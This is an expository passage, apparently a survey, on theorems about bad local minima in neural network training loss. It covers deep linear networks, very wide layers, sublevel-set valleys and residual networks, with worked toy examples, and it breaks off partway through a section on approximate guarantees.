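# Do very deep networks have bad local minima? Theorems on driving training loss to near zero

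## What the claim says

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called weights. Training changes the weights until the network's outputs on a set of examples are close to the desired outputs. The usual methods repeatedly make the small change to the weights that lowers the error fastest. They can get stuck in a bad local minimum of the error surface, where no small change helps although much better weights exist elsewhere. *The Global Landscape of Neural Networks* (Sun, Li and colleagues, 2020) dates the study of such surfaces to the 1980s.

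Large networks nevertheless tend to train well, and theorists have tried to prove that local minima do no harm in suitable networks. One line of work concerns depth, the number of layers. *Maximum-and-Concatenation Networks* (Xie, Kong and colleagues, 2020) introduced an architecture, MCN, and stated that with enough layers, every local minimum has a training loss as close to zero as one likes. At face value this is a remarkable claim, because it means that a local training method that settles at any minimum of a deep enough MCN will have reached a low loss. How much the claim implies depends on definitions that differ between papers in this area.

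### Networks, training loss and minima

The standard network transforms its input x in layers. Each layer multiplies the vector it receives by a matrix of weights, adds a vector of constants, and applies a fixed function φ, the activation, to every entry. The last layer, the readout, usually has no activation. With three layers of weights the network computes

f(x) = W₃ φ(W₂ φ(W₁x + b₁) + b₂).

A network's depth is its number of layers of weights (here three), and a layer's width is the number of entries in its output. A common activation is the rectified linear unit (ReLU), φ(t) = max(t, 0), which leaves positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero. The symbol θ stands for all the weights, including the added constants.

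Training needs a measure of error. Given n examples, with inputs x₁, …, xₙ and targets y₁, …, yₙ, the training loss is the average

L(θ) = (1/n) · Σᵢ ℓ(f(xᵢ), yᵢ),

where ℓ compares one output with one target. The square loss, ℓ(z, y) = ‖z − y‖², is the usual choice for predicting numbers.

A global minimum is a setting of the weights with the lowest training loss the given network can reach. A local minimum is a setting where no sufficiently small change to the weights lowers the loss. The definition allows ties, so a point on a flat plateau counts as a local minimum if nothing nearby is lower. A saddle point is a point where the gradient (the vector of slopes in all weight directions) is zero, but some small changes raise the loss and others lower it.

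The smallest interesting case is a network with two layers, one unit in each, no activation, and a single training example with input 1 and target 1. Its training loss is (w₁w₂ − 1)², where w₁ and w₂ are the two weights. Sun and colleagues use the same toy example. The loss is zero wherever w₁w₂ = 1, a curve with two separate branches. The surface is not bowl-shaped, because (1, 1) and (−1, −1) both lie on this curve but the loss halfway between them, at (0, 0), is 1. The gradient has entries 2(w₁w₂ − 1)w₂ and 2(w₁w₂ − 1)w₁, which are both zero only on the zero-loss curve and at the origin. For small nonzero t, the loss at (t, t) is (t² − 1)², which is below 1, and the loss at (t, −t) is (t² + 1)², which is above 1. The origin is therefore a saddle point, and every local minimum is global.

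Adding a ReLU after the first weight creates a bad local minimum, which is a local minimum whose training loss is higher than the network's global minimum. The loss becomes (w₂ · max(w₁, 0) − 1)². At w₁ = −1, the output is 0 and stays 0 under every small change to either weight, so the loss stays at 1. The point is therefore a local minimum, but w₁ = w₂ = 1 gives zero loss.

Papers differ on what makes a local minimum bad. Xie and colleagues call one bad if its training error is large, regardless of the network's global minimum. *Revisiting Landscape Analysis in Deep Neural Networks* (Liang, Sun and Srikant, 2019) calls one good if the network classifies every training example correctly, a criterion based on the number of mistakes, not the loss.

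### Convex in the output, not in the weights

A function g is convex if the straight line between any two points of its graph never runs below the graph. In symbols, for all u and v and every t between 0 and 1,

g(tu + (1−t)v) ≤ t·g(u) + (1−t)·g(v).

Strong convexity asks for a definite gap. Garrigos and Gower (2023), in *Handbook of Convergence Theorems for (Stochastic) Gradient Methods*, call g strongly convex with constant μ > 0 if

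g(tu + (1−t)v) ≤ t·g(u) + (1−t)·g(v) − (μ/2)·t(1−t)·‖u − v‖².

Equivalently, g remains convex after one subtracts the parabola (μ/2)‖u‖², so it curves upward at least that fast in every direction. For the square loss, as a function of the output z, the inequality is an equality with μ = 2. (Authors who put a factor ½ in front of the square get μ = 1.)

A continuous strongly convex function has exactly one minimiser. If it is also differentiable, its value exceeds the minimum by at most ‖∇g‖²/(2μ), so a small gradient guarantees that the value is close to the minimum.

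The depth theorems assume that the loss is strongly convex in the network's output. This convexity does not carry over to the weights, as the two-weight example shows. As a function of the output z = w₁w₂, the loss (z − 1)² is a parabola. Its slope in z at the origin is −2, so raising the output would lower the loss. But at the origin the slope in w₁ is −2w₂ and the slope in w₂ is −2w₁, and both are zero because both weights are zero. The slope in the weights can therefore be zero where the slope in the output is not. Nearly every argument about local minima in networks is an attempt to show that this cannot happen at a local minimum, or that it does little harm when it does.

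Even in a linear model, a loss that is strongly convex in the outputs may not be strongly convex in the weights. Garrigos and Gower note that the least-squares loss ½‖Φw − y‖² is strongly convex in w only if the matrix Φ maps different weights to different outputs, which is impossible when there are more weights than examples. The loss is then still convex, so it has no bad local minima, but it is flat in some directions.

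Classification usually uses another loss, cross-entropy. The network produces one score per class, the softmax function turns the scores into probabilities by exponentiating them and dividing by their sum, and the loss is −log p, where p is the probability of the correct class. This loss is convex in the scores but not strongly convex. *Early-stopping for Transformer model training* (2025) contains a short proof. Adding the same constant to every score leaves all probabilities unchanged, so the loss has no curvature in that direction. The two-class version, the logistic loss log(1 + e^(−yz)) with labels y = ±1, has no flat direction, but its curvature approaches zero as the score grows, so no single μ works for all outputs.

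Cross-entropy is also positive at every finite score, because p never reaches 1. A network can push it towards zero only by making its scores, and hence its weights, grow without bound. Adding a small multiple of ‖z‖² to the loss restores strong convexity but raises the minimum above zero. Without that term, cross-entropy is not strongly convex, so a depth theorem that assumes strong convexity covers ordinary regression but not the loss that most classifiers use.

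### Three kinds of theorem

Results that go by the name "no bad local minima" differ in the yardstick against which they measure a local minimum.

The best-known form of the claim is that all local minima are global, meaning that if θ is a local minimum, L(θ) equals the lowest loss this network can reach. Deep linear networks, which have no activation functions, are the standard example. Furman, Wäldchen and colleagues (2026), in *Benign Loss Landscapes Can Coexist with Worst-Case Hardness*, describe the current usage, in which a landscape is "benign" if all local minima are global or, more weakly, if a path leads away from every suboptimal local minimum without the loss ever increasing.

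Under a comparison guarantee, every local minimum of the network is at least as good as the best model of some simpler class, such as linear models. In Xie and colleagues' main theorem, the simpler class is the same architecture with one layer removed. The strength of such a result depends on how well the simpler class fits the data.

A near-zero guarantee bounds training loss in absolute terms. For every ε above 0, there is a depth D such that all local minima of networks deeper than D have training loss at most ε. The corollary about depth in the MCN paper has this form and assumes a differentiable and strongly convex loss.

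That all local minima are global does not give a near-zero guarantee. Take three examples with inputs −1, 0 and 1 and targets 1, 0 and 1, which the function x² fits perfectly. Train a linear network with one unit per layer and any number of layers. Its output is p·x, where p is the product of all its weights, and its training loss with the square loss is

[(−p − 1)² + 0 + (p − 1)²]/3 = (2 + 2p²)/3.

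The slope in any one weight is 4p/3 times the product of the other weights. If p is not zero, none of those products is zero, so the gradient vanishes only where p = 0. There the loss is 2/3, its lowest possible value. So at every depth, every local minimum is global and has loss 2/3. Adding a trainable constant to the output lowers the minimum loss to 2/9, and adding depth does not lower it further. Xie and colleagues object to earlier work on the grounds that even the global minima of a poorly designed network can have a large training error.

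The converse fails too. Suppose that in a family of networks, the one with l layers has a global minimum of zero loss and a local minimum of loss 1/l. For any ε, the depth D = 1/ε (rounded up) satisfies the near-zero guarantee, yet every network in the family has a bad local minimum in the strict sense. Such minima would rarely matter in practice once the network is deep enough, because a user usually needs only a loss close to zero. This makes the near-zero form attractive.

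A near-zero guarantee follows if all local minima are global and the best reachable loss tends to zero with depth. It also follows from a comparison guarantee if the simpler class improves with depth until it fits the data. Xie and colleagues take this second route, combining their comparison between depths with a theorem on which functions MCNs can approximate. Both routes need a result about the shape of the loss surface and another about what the network can express, and the conclusion doesn't follow if either has a gap.

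A guarantee of near-zero training loss also requires conditions on the data. If two examples have the same input but targets 0 and 1, the best output for both is ½, and the average square loss on the pair is at least ¼. Xie and colleagues therefore assume that all training inputs are distinct. When the guarantee holds, it also implies perfect classification of the training set. With labels ±1 and the sign of the output as the prediction, each mistake adds at least 1 to the total square loss, so an average loss below 1/n on n examples means that every example is classified correctly.

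### What the depth may depend on

In the near-zero guarantee, for given training data and a given tolerance ε, there is a depth D, which may depend on both, such that the bound holds at every local minimum of every network in the family deeper than D. The guarantee puts no limit on the size of D, so it implies nothing about a particular 50-layer network on a particular data set unless one also knows that D is below 50 for those data.

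In the claim, the depth D can depend on ε. If one D worked for every ε, all local minima beyond that depth would have a loss of exactly zero, which is a much stronger claim.

The dependence on the data is unavoidable in most cases because the loss scales with the targets. Suppose the network ends in a trained linear readout and the loss is the square loss. Multiplying all targets and readout weights by 10 multiplies every error by 10 and the loss by 100, and local minima remain local minima. So if a network of some depth has a local minimum with positive loss for some targets, large enough multiples of those targets push that loss above any ε. No single depth can then keep the loss at local minima below ε for targets of every size, unless all local minima beyond that depth have zero loss.

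If a network's training loss has no local minima, any statement about "every local minimum" is true, even that they all have high loss. This absence of local minima occurs, for example, when a linear model is trained with the logistic loss and some choice of weights classifies every training example correctly. Starting from any weights, a step in the direction of those correct weights lowers the loss on every example. *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data* (Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues, 2017) shows that in this situation gradient descent makes the weights grow forever, and only their direction converges.

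Strong convexity in the output does not exclude such behaviour, because the best output may be one that no finite weights produce. *Landscape analysis for shallow neural networks* (Ibragimov, Mukhammadiev and Salimova, 2026) analyses networks with one hidden layer and the activation tᵈ, trained to reproduce a sloping straight line with the square loss, integrated over an interval of inputs. With fewer than d hidden units, the loss can get arbitrarily close to zero but never reach it, and any sequence of weights that drives it to zero must diverge. Local minima can still exist. For a single cubic unit and the target f(x) = x on the interval from −1 to 1, the paper's classification yields a local minimum at the output 1.4x³, where the loss works out to 8/75, or about 0.11. Because there is no global minimum, the sensible comparison is with the greatest lower bound of the loss, which is zero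 here.

Modifying the loss can also remove all of a network's local minima. *Eliminating All Bad Local Minima from Loss Landscapes* (Sohl-Dickstein and Kawaguchi, 2019) modifies an arbitrary loss so that the new loss has zero gradient only where the original loss is zero. The result assumes that such a point exists. If it does not, the modified loss has no point of zero gradient, and any theorem about its local minima is vacuous. One way to rule this out is to show that the network attains its lowest loss at some finite weights, since a global minimum is also a local one.

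Even a nontrivial theorem about local minima covers only points where training might stop. For the three-weight linear network with loss (xyz − 1)², all local minima are global, with loss 0. Sun and colleagues point to the sequence x = −1/k, y = √k, z = 1/k, along which the loss falls towards 1 while y grows without bound. A method that followed this path would keep reducing the loss but never do better than a network that always outputs zero.

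A benign loss surface also does not guarantee fast training. Furman and colleagues studied tree tensor networks, which combine their inputs through a tree of maps that are linear in each argument. If such a network can represent the target, every local minimum with the smallest weights among equivalent settings is global. These networks can represent the parity function (whether the number of ones in a string of bits is odd), but gradient descent cannot learn it in a number of steps polynomial in the string's length. In their analysis, the obstacle is a very flat saddle point, where the first term in the loss's Taylor expansion that allows a decrease has an order that grows in proportion to the number of inputs.

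## Linear and very wide networks: why every local minimum is global

There are two standard ways to prove that a network has no bad local minima. One is to remove the activations, so that the network can compute only linear functions. The other is to keep the activations and give some layer about as many units as there are training examples. Both have to deal with the difficulty in the two-weight example, where the loss has zero slope in the weights but not in the output.

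### From the factors to the product

A linear network with k layers computes Wₖ⋯W₂W₁x. Its training loss depends on the weights only through the product A = Wₖ⋯W₂W₁, so we can write it as g(A). If the loss is convex in the network's output, g is convex in A, and minimizing the loss over A directly would be a convex problem. Minimizing it over the factors W₁, …, Wₖ is not a convex problem, and the question is whether splitting A into factors creates bad local minima.

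Baldi and Hornik showed in 1989 that two-layer linear networks with the square loss have no bad local minima, under some conditions on the data, and they conjectured the same for deeper linear networks. *Deep Learning without Poor Local Minima* (Kawaguchi, 2016) proved the conjecture for every depth and every choice of widths. *Deep Linear Networks with Arbitrary Loss* (Laurent and von Brecht, 2018) gave a much shorter proof that works for any convex differentiable loss and any data. The proof requires every hidden layer to be at least as wide as the narrower of the input and output layers, so that the product of the weight matrices can equal any matrix of the right shape.

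In the two-layer case, let (W₁, W₂) be a local minimum, let G be the gradient of g at A = W₂W₁, and suppose that the hidden layer is at least as wide as the input. By the chain rule, the gradient in W₂ is GW₁ᵀ and the gradient in W₁ is W₂ᵀG. Both are zero at a local minimum. It is enough to show that G is zero, because g is convex and any point where its gradient is zero is a global minimum.

If W₁ maps different inputs to different vectors, GW₁ᵀ = 0 already forces G = 0. The harder case is a W₁ that loses information about the input. Its columns then do not span the space of hidden vectors, so there is a unit vector u with uᵀW₁ = 0. Now change W₂ to W₂ + δwuᵀ, where w is any vector of the output's size and δ is a small positive number. The product does not change, because uᵀW₁ = 0, so the loss does not change either. For small δ the new point is also a local minimum, since a small neighbourhood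 of it lies inside the neighbourhood in which no point was lower than the original one. Its gradient in W₁ is therefore zero:

(W₂ + δwuᵀ)ᵀG = 0.

Subtracting W₂ᵀG = 0 leaves δu(wᵀG) = 0, so wᵀG = 0. This holds for every w, so G = 0.

The same move explains why the origin is not a local minimum of (w₁w₂ − 1)². Moving from (0, 0) to (0, t) keeps the loss at 1, but the slope in w₁ becomes −2t, so the loss can fall. For more than two layers, Laurent and von Brecht find the first partial product Wⱼ⋯W₁ that loses information and change every layer above it in this way. They then remove those layers from the resulting equations one at a time until only G = 0 remains. If the output is narrower than the input, they transpose all the matrices and repeat the argument.

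The loss has to be differentiable. Laurent and von Brecht give a counterexample with one input, one hidden unit and two outputs p and q, where the loss is |p| + max(1 − q, 0) up to a constant. When the first weight is 0 and the readout is (1, 0), both outputs are 0 and the loss is 1. Changing the weights slightly, to a and (1 + b, c), gives a loss of |a|(1 + b) + 1 − ac, which is never below 1 when b and c are small. The starting point is therefore a local minimum, but it is not global, because the network can also produce p = 0 and q = 1, which gives a loss of 0.

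### Bottlenecks

A hidden layer narrower than both the input and the output is a bottleneck. It limits the rank of the product, which is the number of independent directions in the product's output. Matrices of limited rank do not form a convex set, so the network may be unable to reach a point with G = 0.

*Depth Creates No Bad Local Minima* (Lu and Kawaguchi, 2017) shows that every local minimum of a deep linear network with the square loss is global. The proof compares the network with a single matrix R whose rank is at most the width of the narrowest layer. If a factor at a local minimum lacks full rank, one can move it to a nearby full-rank matrix without changing the loss, because fitting one factor with the others fixed is a least-squares problem with many solutions. Once the product has the highest rank that the narrowest layer allows, small changes to the factors can produce any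 small change to the product that the rank limit permits. A local minimum in the factors therefore has the same loss as some local minimum of the problem in R, and the paper proves that all local minima of that problem are global.

They assume that no input coordinate is a linear combination of the others across the training set, and likewise for the target coordinates. Kawaguchi's original proof needed more conditions, including that certain eigenvalues computed from the data are all different. Zhang (2020), in *Depth creates no more spurious local minima*, removed all conditions on the data for the square loss.

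Zhang's main theorem is that, for any convex differentiable loss, a deep linear network has a bad local minimum exactly when the two-layer network with the same bottleneck width has one on the same data and loss. The theorem does not determine which losses other than the square loss rule out bad local minima in two-layer networks.

Even with a strongly convex loss, a linear network can have a local minimum that is not global. One example is a network with two inputs, one hidden unit and two outputs, trained on the examples (1, 0) and (0, 1) with targets (2, 0) and (0, 1). The loss is the sum of squared errors, with errors on outputs whose target is 0 counted three times. If the hidden unit is connected only to the second input and the second output, both with weight 1, the network fits the second example and outputs zero on the first, for a total loss of 4. Adding a small weight s from the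 hidden unit to the first output and a small weight t from the first input to the hidden unit changes the loss by about −4st + 3(s² + t²). Since 4st is at most 2(s² + t²), the loss cannot fall. This is a local minimum, although a network that fits the first example instead has a total loss of 1. If all errors had equal weight, the added term would be only s² + t², and taking s = t would lower the loss, which agrees with the theorem for the square loss.

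### What depth adds to a linear network

Depth does not enlarge the set of functions that a linear network can compute, because the product of fifty matrices is still one matrix. Extra layers can only restrict the set, and only if one of them is a bottleneck. The loss at the global minimum is therefore at best that of ordinary linear regression, as with the x² data earlier, so near-zero loss can be guaranteed only if a linear function fits the data.

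Extra layers do change the saddle points. Kawaguchi showed, under the conditions on the data mentioned above, that with one hidden layer every saddle point has a direction in which the loss curves downwards. With two or more hidden layers, some saddle points have no such direction. For example, a network with one unit per layer and loss (w₁w₂⋯wₖ − 1)² has such a saddle point at the origin when k ≥ 3. If all weights equal a small number t, the loss is about 1 − 2tᵏ. Moving from the origin to t = 0.1 therefore lowers the loss by about 0.02 when k = 2, but by only about 2 × 10⁻¹⁰ when k = 10. The origin is not a local minimum at any depth, but a training method that starts near it in a deep network has almost no slope to follow.

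Kawaguchi also stated the result for networks with ReLU activations. The proof treats each path through the network as switched on or off at random, independently of the inputs and weights, and averages over the switches, which reduces the ReLU network to a linear one. Kawaguchi takes the independence assumption from earlier work and calls it unrealistic, because in a real ReLU network the inputs and weights determine which paths are on. The theorem is therefore better read as another result about linear networks.

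### A layer as wide as the training set

The argument for wide networks also works for nonlinear models. Suppose the last hidden layer has m units, and let F be the n × m feature matrix whose rows are that layer's outputs on the n training examples. If V is the matrix of readout weights, the network's outputs on the training set are Z = FV. Let S be the matrix of derivatives of the training loss with respect to the entries of Z. By the chain rule, the gradient of the loss with respect to V is FᵀS.

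Suppose F has rank n, meaning that its rows, one per example, are linearly independent. This requires m ≥ n. Then FᵀS = 0 only if S = 0, so the derivative of the loss with respect to every output on every example is zero. A convex loss is therefore at its minimum over all possible outputs. For the square loss, this means that Z equals the targets and the loss is zero. The argument works for any hidden weights that give F rank n.

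If the training loss is strongly convex in the outputs Z with constant μ, the result extends to points where the gradient is small but not zero. The norm of S is at most the norm of the readout gradient FᵀS divided by s, where s is the smallest singular value of F (the smallest factor by which Fᵀ stretches any vector). The excess loss is therefore at most ‖FᵀS‖²/(2μs²). This bound is weak when the rows of F are almost linearly dependent, because s is then close to zero.

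The argument fails where F has a lower rank, and width alone does not prevent this. The small ReLU network with the bad local minimum at w₁ = −1 has as many hidden units as training examples, one of each. At that minimum its feature matrix is the single number 0, and small changes to the weights leave it at 0.

Nguyen and Hein (2017), in *The Loss Surface of Deep and Wide Neural Networks*, extended the full-rank argument to a wide layer anywhere in a deep network. Let S now contain the slopes of the loss with respect to the next layer's sums before the activation. If the gradient with respect to that next layer's weights and constants is zero, then FᵀS = 0 and each column of S adds up to zero. If F with an added column of ones has rank n, then S = 0. Because of the added column, n − 1 units in the wide layer are enough.

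It remains to show that the slopes at the output are also zero. The slopes at one layer are the slopes at the next layer, multiplied by the connecting weights and then, entry by entry, by the derivative of the activation. If the derivative is positive everywhere and the weight matrix has rank equal to the number of units in the next layer, neither multiplication can turn nonzero slopes into zero. Zero slopes at one layer then imply zero slopes at the next, and so on up to the output. The rank condition requires that no later layer be wider than the one before it. ReLU fails the condition on the derivative, which is zero for negative inputs, while the sigmoid 1/(1 + e^(−t)), the hyperbolic tangent and softplus, a smooth version of ReLU, meet it.

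Nguyen and Hein also show that F has the required rank for almost all weights, provided that the training inputs are all distinct. They first construct one setting of the weights that gives this rank, by ordering the examples along a direction in which all of them differ and making each unit switch at one particular example. As these transitions get steeper, the feature matrix approaches a staircase pattern of full rank. The activations are analytic (equal to their Taylor series near every point), so the determinant that tests for full rank is an analytic function of the weights. Such a function is either zero everywhere or zero only on a set of volume zero, and the construction rules out the first case.

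A local minimum could still lie in that exceptional set. To exclude this, Nguyen and Hein's main theorem assumes that the critical point is non-degenerate, meaning that the matrix of second derivatives in the weights of certain layers after the wide one, always including the next one, is invertible. This assumption fails whenever the wide layer has n or more units. F with the column of ones then has more columns than rows, so some nonzero combination of its columns is zero. Adding a multiple of its coefficients to the incoming weights of a unit in the next layer doesn't change the network's outputs on the training set. The loss is therefore flat in that direction whatever the other later weights are, so the matrix of second derivatives is not invertible. The theorem applies only when the layer has exactly n − 1 units, and in that case non-degeneracy already implies full rank.

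For wider layers, a critical point is guaranteed to be a global minimum if its features and later weights have full rank. This covers almost all settings of the hidden weights but not all local minima. Nguyen and Hein conjecture that rank-deficient later weights never produce a bad local minimum, because full-rank matrices lie arbitrarily close and give the network more freedom. But that freedom does not by itself guarantee that a small change can lower the loss, and bad local minima do exist for ordinary activations, as a later section shows.

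### Valleys and basins

Because these exceptional points are hard to rule out, later work proved weaker results that allow them. These results use the sublevel set of the loss at height α, which is the set of all weights with a loss below α and may consist of several disconnected pieces. Nguyen, Mukkamala and Hein (2018), in *On the Loss Landscape of a Class of Deep Neural Networks*, call each connected piece a valley, and call a valley bad if the loss inside it cannot get arbitrarily close to the lowest possible value (zero for their loss). If there are no bad valleys, then from any starting weights there is a path that brings the loss arbitrarily close to that value without raising it above its starting level by more than a fixed amount, which can be chosen as small as desired.

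Bad valleys and bad local minima are different things. The function 1 + (3x² − 1)e^(−x²) has a single local minimum, with value 0 at x = 0. It rises on both sides to about 1.79 and then falls towards 1 as x moves further from 0. A path that starts at x = 2 and always moves downhill goes to infinity and never gets below 1. The only local minimum is therefore global, but there are two bad valleys. Nguyen (2019), in *On Connected Sublevel Sets in Deep Learning*, makes this point with similar pictures. The ReLU example has a bad local minimum but no bad valley. From w₁ = −1 one can set w₂ to 1 and raise w₁ to 0 without raising the loss, and then raise w₁ to 1, which brings the loss down to zero. Gradient descent would still stay where it started, because the gradient on the plateau is zero.

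Nguyen, Mukkamala and Hein study deep networks with the cross-entropy loss in which at least n hidden units connect directly to the output. The units can sit in any layers. The activations must be analytic and strictly increasing, and the n units must be sigmoids or similar, or softplus units with an extra condition on the wiring. The proof that no valley is bad reuses the full-rank argument:

1. A valley is an open set, so it has positive volume and contains a point where the n units have a full-rank feature matrix.
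2. With those features, some readout weights bring the loss as close to zero as one likes.
3. Moving the readout in a straight line towards those weights keeps the loss below α, because the loss is convex in the readout. The whole line therefore stays in the valley.

Of all the results here, this one comes closest to a theorem about depth. For 1,000 examples, 100 hidden layers of 10 sigmoid units are enough if every unit connects to the output. But depth helps only by adding units connected to the output, so one hidden layer of 1,000 units would work equally well. The proof also gives a training method, which is to choose the hidden layers' weights at random and solve a linear system for the output weights. In the paper's experiments, this method generalised much worse than ordinary training of the same networks, which suggests that for networks of this size, reaching zero training loss is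 easier than generalising well.

Nguyen (2019) proved that there are no bad valleys for any convex loss if some layer has at least n units and the widths strictly decrease from the next layer to the output. The activation must be strictly monotonic and take every real value, and it must not be a combination of shifted copies of itself. Leaky ReLU, which has a small positive slope for negative inputs, meets these conditions, but ReLU does not. With 2n units in the first hidden layer and the same conditions on the later ones, every sublevel set is connected, so the global minima, if any exist, also form a connected set. *A Note on Connectivity of Sublevel Sets in Deep Learning* (Nguyen, 2021) lowered the required width from 2n to n + 1 and showed that n units can be too few in a network with one hidden layer. In the two-weight example, adding a second unit likewise joins the two branches of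 zero loss into the connected set w₁w₂ + w₃w₄ = 1.

*On the Benefit of Width for Neural Networks* (Li, Ding and Sun, 2020) proves a weaker result about the shape of the surface but allows any continuous activation, including ReLU. It defines a basin as a closed and bounded set of weights on which the loss is strictly lower than at all nearby points outside the set. A basin is bad if it contains no global minimum. A bad basin always lies in a bad valley, but a valley that slopes away to infinity, as in the example above, need not contain a basin. The paper proves that a fully connected network has no bad basins if its last hidden layer has at least n units, the loss is convex, and there is a single coordinate in which all the training inputs differ.

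They first treat smooth activations, for which a tiny change to the weights makes the feature matrix full rank and opens a descending path. They then approximate any continuous activation by such smooth ones and show that bad basins remain absent in the limit. The number n is sharp in the sense that, for any n different scalar inputs, they construct targets and a network with one hidden layer of n − 1 units that has a bad basin.

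The theorem compares a basin only with the network's own global minimum, so it does not guarantee a low loss. It holds for any continuous activation, including the linear one, and a network with linear activation cannot fit the x² data at any width.

A layer with n units is feasible in practice. Li and colleagues note that ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled images, has about 1.2 million training examples, while the widest layers of the image networks VGG and Inception have about 3 million and 1.3 million units. However, the units in those layers share weights, while the theorem applies to fully connected layers.

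### Requirements side by side

The condition in each of these results depends on the number of training examples, n, or on the widths of neighbouring layers, but not on depth. Adding layers to a network that fails the condition does not help unless the new units connect to the output.

| Result | Depth | Width | Activation | Loss | What it excludes | Near-zero loss? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
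| Kawaguchi; Lu and Kawaguchi; Zhang | any | any | none | square | bad local minima | no, only the best linear fit the widths allow |
| Laurent and von Brecht | any | thinnest layer is input or output | none | convex, differentiable | bad local minima | no, only the best linear fit |
| Nguyen and Hein | any | one layer of at least n − 1 units, later layers no wider than the one before | analytic, increasing | square and similar | bad critical points with full-rank features and later weights | yes, at the points covered |
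| Nguyen and colleagues | any | n units connected to the output | analytic, increasing, such as sigmoid | cross-entropy | bad valleys | a path to it exists |
| Nguyen, 2019 | any | one layer of at least n units, then strictly decreasing | such as leaky ReLU | convex | bad valleys | a path to the loss's lowest value exists |
| Li and colleagues | any | last hidden layer of at least n units | any continuous | convex | bad basins | no, only the network's own minimum |

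## Skip connections: local minima no worse than a simpler model

Nonlinear networks of moderate width can have bad local minima, so a theorem covering them cannot guarantee that every local minimum is global. One weaker result is a comparison guarantee, which here means that local minima have training loss no higher than that of the best linear model. Proofs of this kind rely on skip connections, which carry an earlier layer's output past later layers. In a residual network (ResNet), each block computes h + g(h), where h is the block's input and g is a small network that computes a correction to it.

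If g is zero, the block passes its input on unchanged, so a deeper ResNet can compute anything that a shallower one can. Extra blocks may still hurt training, because a local method may not find weights that do as well. The theorems below address this problem.

### One block and a linear readout

Shamir (2018), in *Are ResNets Provably Better than Linear Predictors?*, studied networks with a single residual block and one output:

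f(x) = wᵀ(x + V z(x)).

The features z(x) can come from any network of any depth, with its own weights. The matrix V and the vector w are also trained. Appending a constant 1 to x and to z(x) adds trainable constants to the model.

The theorem guarantees that every local minimum has a training loss no higher than that of the best linear predictor aᵀx. The loss must be convex and twice differentiable in the output and meet a mild smoothness condition. The entries of V must be free to vary independently, which rules out convolutional layers, where many entries share one value. The theorem requires nothing of the data or of z, which need not be differentiable in its own weights.

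The proof needs only the gradients in w and V. Write zᵢ for z(xᵢ) and rᵢ for the slope of the loss at the network's output on example i. If w is not zero, two equations hold at a local minimum:

- The gradient in V is w(Σᵢ rᵢzᵢ)ᵀ/n. It is zero, so Σᵢ rᵢzᵢ = 0.
- The gradient in w is Σᵢ rᵢ(xᵢ + Vzᵢ)/n. It is also zero, and the Vzᵢ terms add up to zero by the first equation, so Σᵢ rᵢxᵢ = 0.

Convexity then gives, for any linear predictor a,

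L(θ) − L_lin(a) ≤ (1/n) Σᵢ rᵢ (f(xᵢ) − aᵀxᵢ) = 0,

where L_lin(a) is the training loss of aᵀx. The right-hand side is zero because f(xᵢ) and aᵀxᵢ are fixed linear combinations of quantities whose weighted sums are zero.

The same calculation gives an explicit direction of descent when some linear predictor a has a lower loss than the network. Changing w by t(a − w) and V by −t·waᵀV/‖w‖², for a small t, moves the output on every example towards the linear predictor's output, from f(x) to f(x) + t(aᵀx − f(x)) to first order in t. Because the loss is convex in the output, it falls at a rate of at least L(θ) − L_lin(a).

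If w is zero, the recipe fails because it divides by ‖w‖². The network then outputs zero on every input, whatever V is. Let s be the average of rᵢzᵢ. A small change p in w together with a change Q in V adds the term pᵀQs to the loss, along with a term that is quadratic in p. If s is not zero, we can choose Q to make pᵀQs negative and p much smaller than Q to make the quadratic term negligible. The loss then falls, so the point is not a local minimum. If s is zero, the gradient in w equals the gradient of the linear model at a = 0. Where that gradient is zero, the zero predictor is the best linear predictor, and the network matches it.

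A skip connection removes the bad local minimum from the opening section, where a small ReLU network was stuck at a loss of 1 with its ReLU off. With the same input and target, both 1, a network with a skip connection computes w(1 + v·max(u, 0)). At u = −1 the ReLU is still off, but the loss is (w − 1)², which training can lower to zero by changing w.

The guarantee does not get stronger with depth. The bound is the loss of the best linear predictor, whether the features z come from a network with one layer or a thousand. A better proof could not turn it into a near-zero guarantee either. In the example from the opening section, the inputs are −1, 0 and 1 and the targets are 1, 0 and 1. Let z be a ReLU network of any depth, with weights that keep every unit in its last hidden layer off, by a clear margin, on all three examples. The units stay off under small changes to the weights, so near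 this point the full network computes a linear function plus a constant. The best such function is the constant 2/3, with a loss of 2/9. Weights that give this function are a local minimum at every depth, although the network can fit the data exactly by computing −(x − 2·max(x, 0)), which equals |x|.

### The exact loss at a local minimum

Shamir left open whether the result holds for networks with several outputs, where a matrix W replaces the vector w. The argument for w ≠ 0 carries over if the rows of W are linearly independent. Linearly dependent rows are harder to handle than w = 0, because W can have them without being zero, so the network's outputs need not be zero.

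*Depth with nonlinearity creates no bad local minima in ResNets* (Kawaguchi and Bengio, 2019) settled the question with a technique that Laurent and von Brecht used for linear networks. If W has dependent rows, some small changes to V leave every output unchanged. Comparing the gradient in W before and after such changes gives Σᵢ zᵢrᵢᵀ = 0, where rᵢ is now the vector of slopes, and the rest of the proof still holds. The conditions are weaker than Shamir's. The loss need only be convex and differentiable in the outputs, and there must be no more outputs than inputs or features. The result therefore covers both cross-entropy and the square loss.

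They also showed that, at every local minimum, the training loss equals the lowest loss that any model of the form Ax + Bz(x) can reach with the features z held fixed at their values at that minimum. For the square loss, this is the error left by linear regression of the targets on x, minus whatever share of that error the part of z that is not a linear function of x can explain.

The loss at a local minimum is strictly below the linear one only if z explains some of the errors that linear regression leaves, although the abstract describes local minima as "guaranteed to further improve via residual representations". If the activations inside z are all linear, z adds nothing. In the example with the units switched off, z is zero on the data, and the formula gives exactly 2/9. Depth can enlarge the set of features that z could compute, but the theorem does not determine which features z computes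 at a particular local minimum.

The input x in these results can be any fixed set of features, such as polynomial terms in the raw input, so the network can be compared with polynomial regression instead of linear regression. If we feed the network x² alongside x in the three-example problem, every local minimum has zero loss. But this improvement comes from the choice of features and would occur without any residual block.

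### Far from the origin, and with a penalty

Training at best ends near a local minimum, so we would like the guarantee to hold approximately at points that are almost local minima. Shamir proved such a bound for points where the gradient in w and V is small and no direction curves down steeply, but it weakens as w and V grow. Some weakening is unavoidable, as shown by the loss ½(w(1 + εv) − 1)², in which the residual block multiplies its input by a tiny fixed factor ε and the target is 1. At w = 0 and v = −1/ε, the gradient is zero and the loss is ½, while a linear predictor reaches zero loss. The most negative curvature there is −ε. With ε = 0.001, the loss is almost flat around this point, so it is nearly a local minimum, and it lies 1,000 units from the origin.

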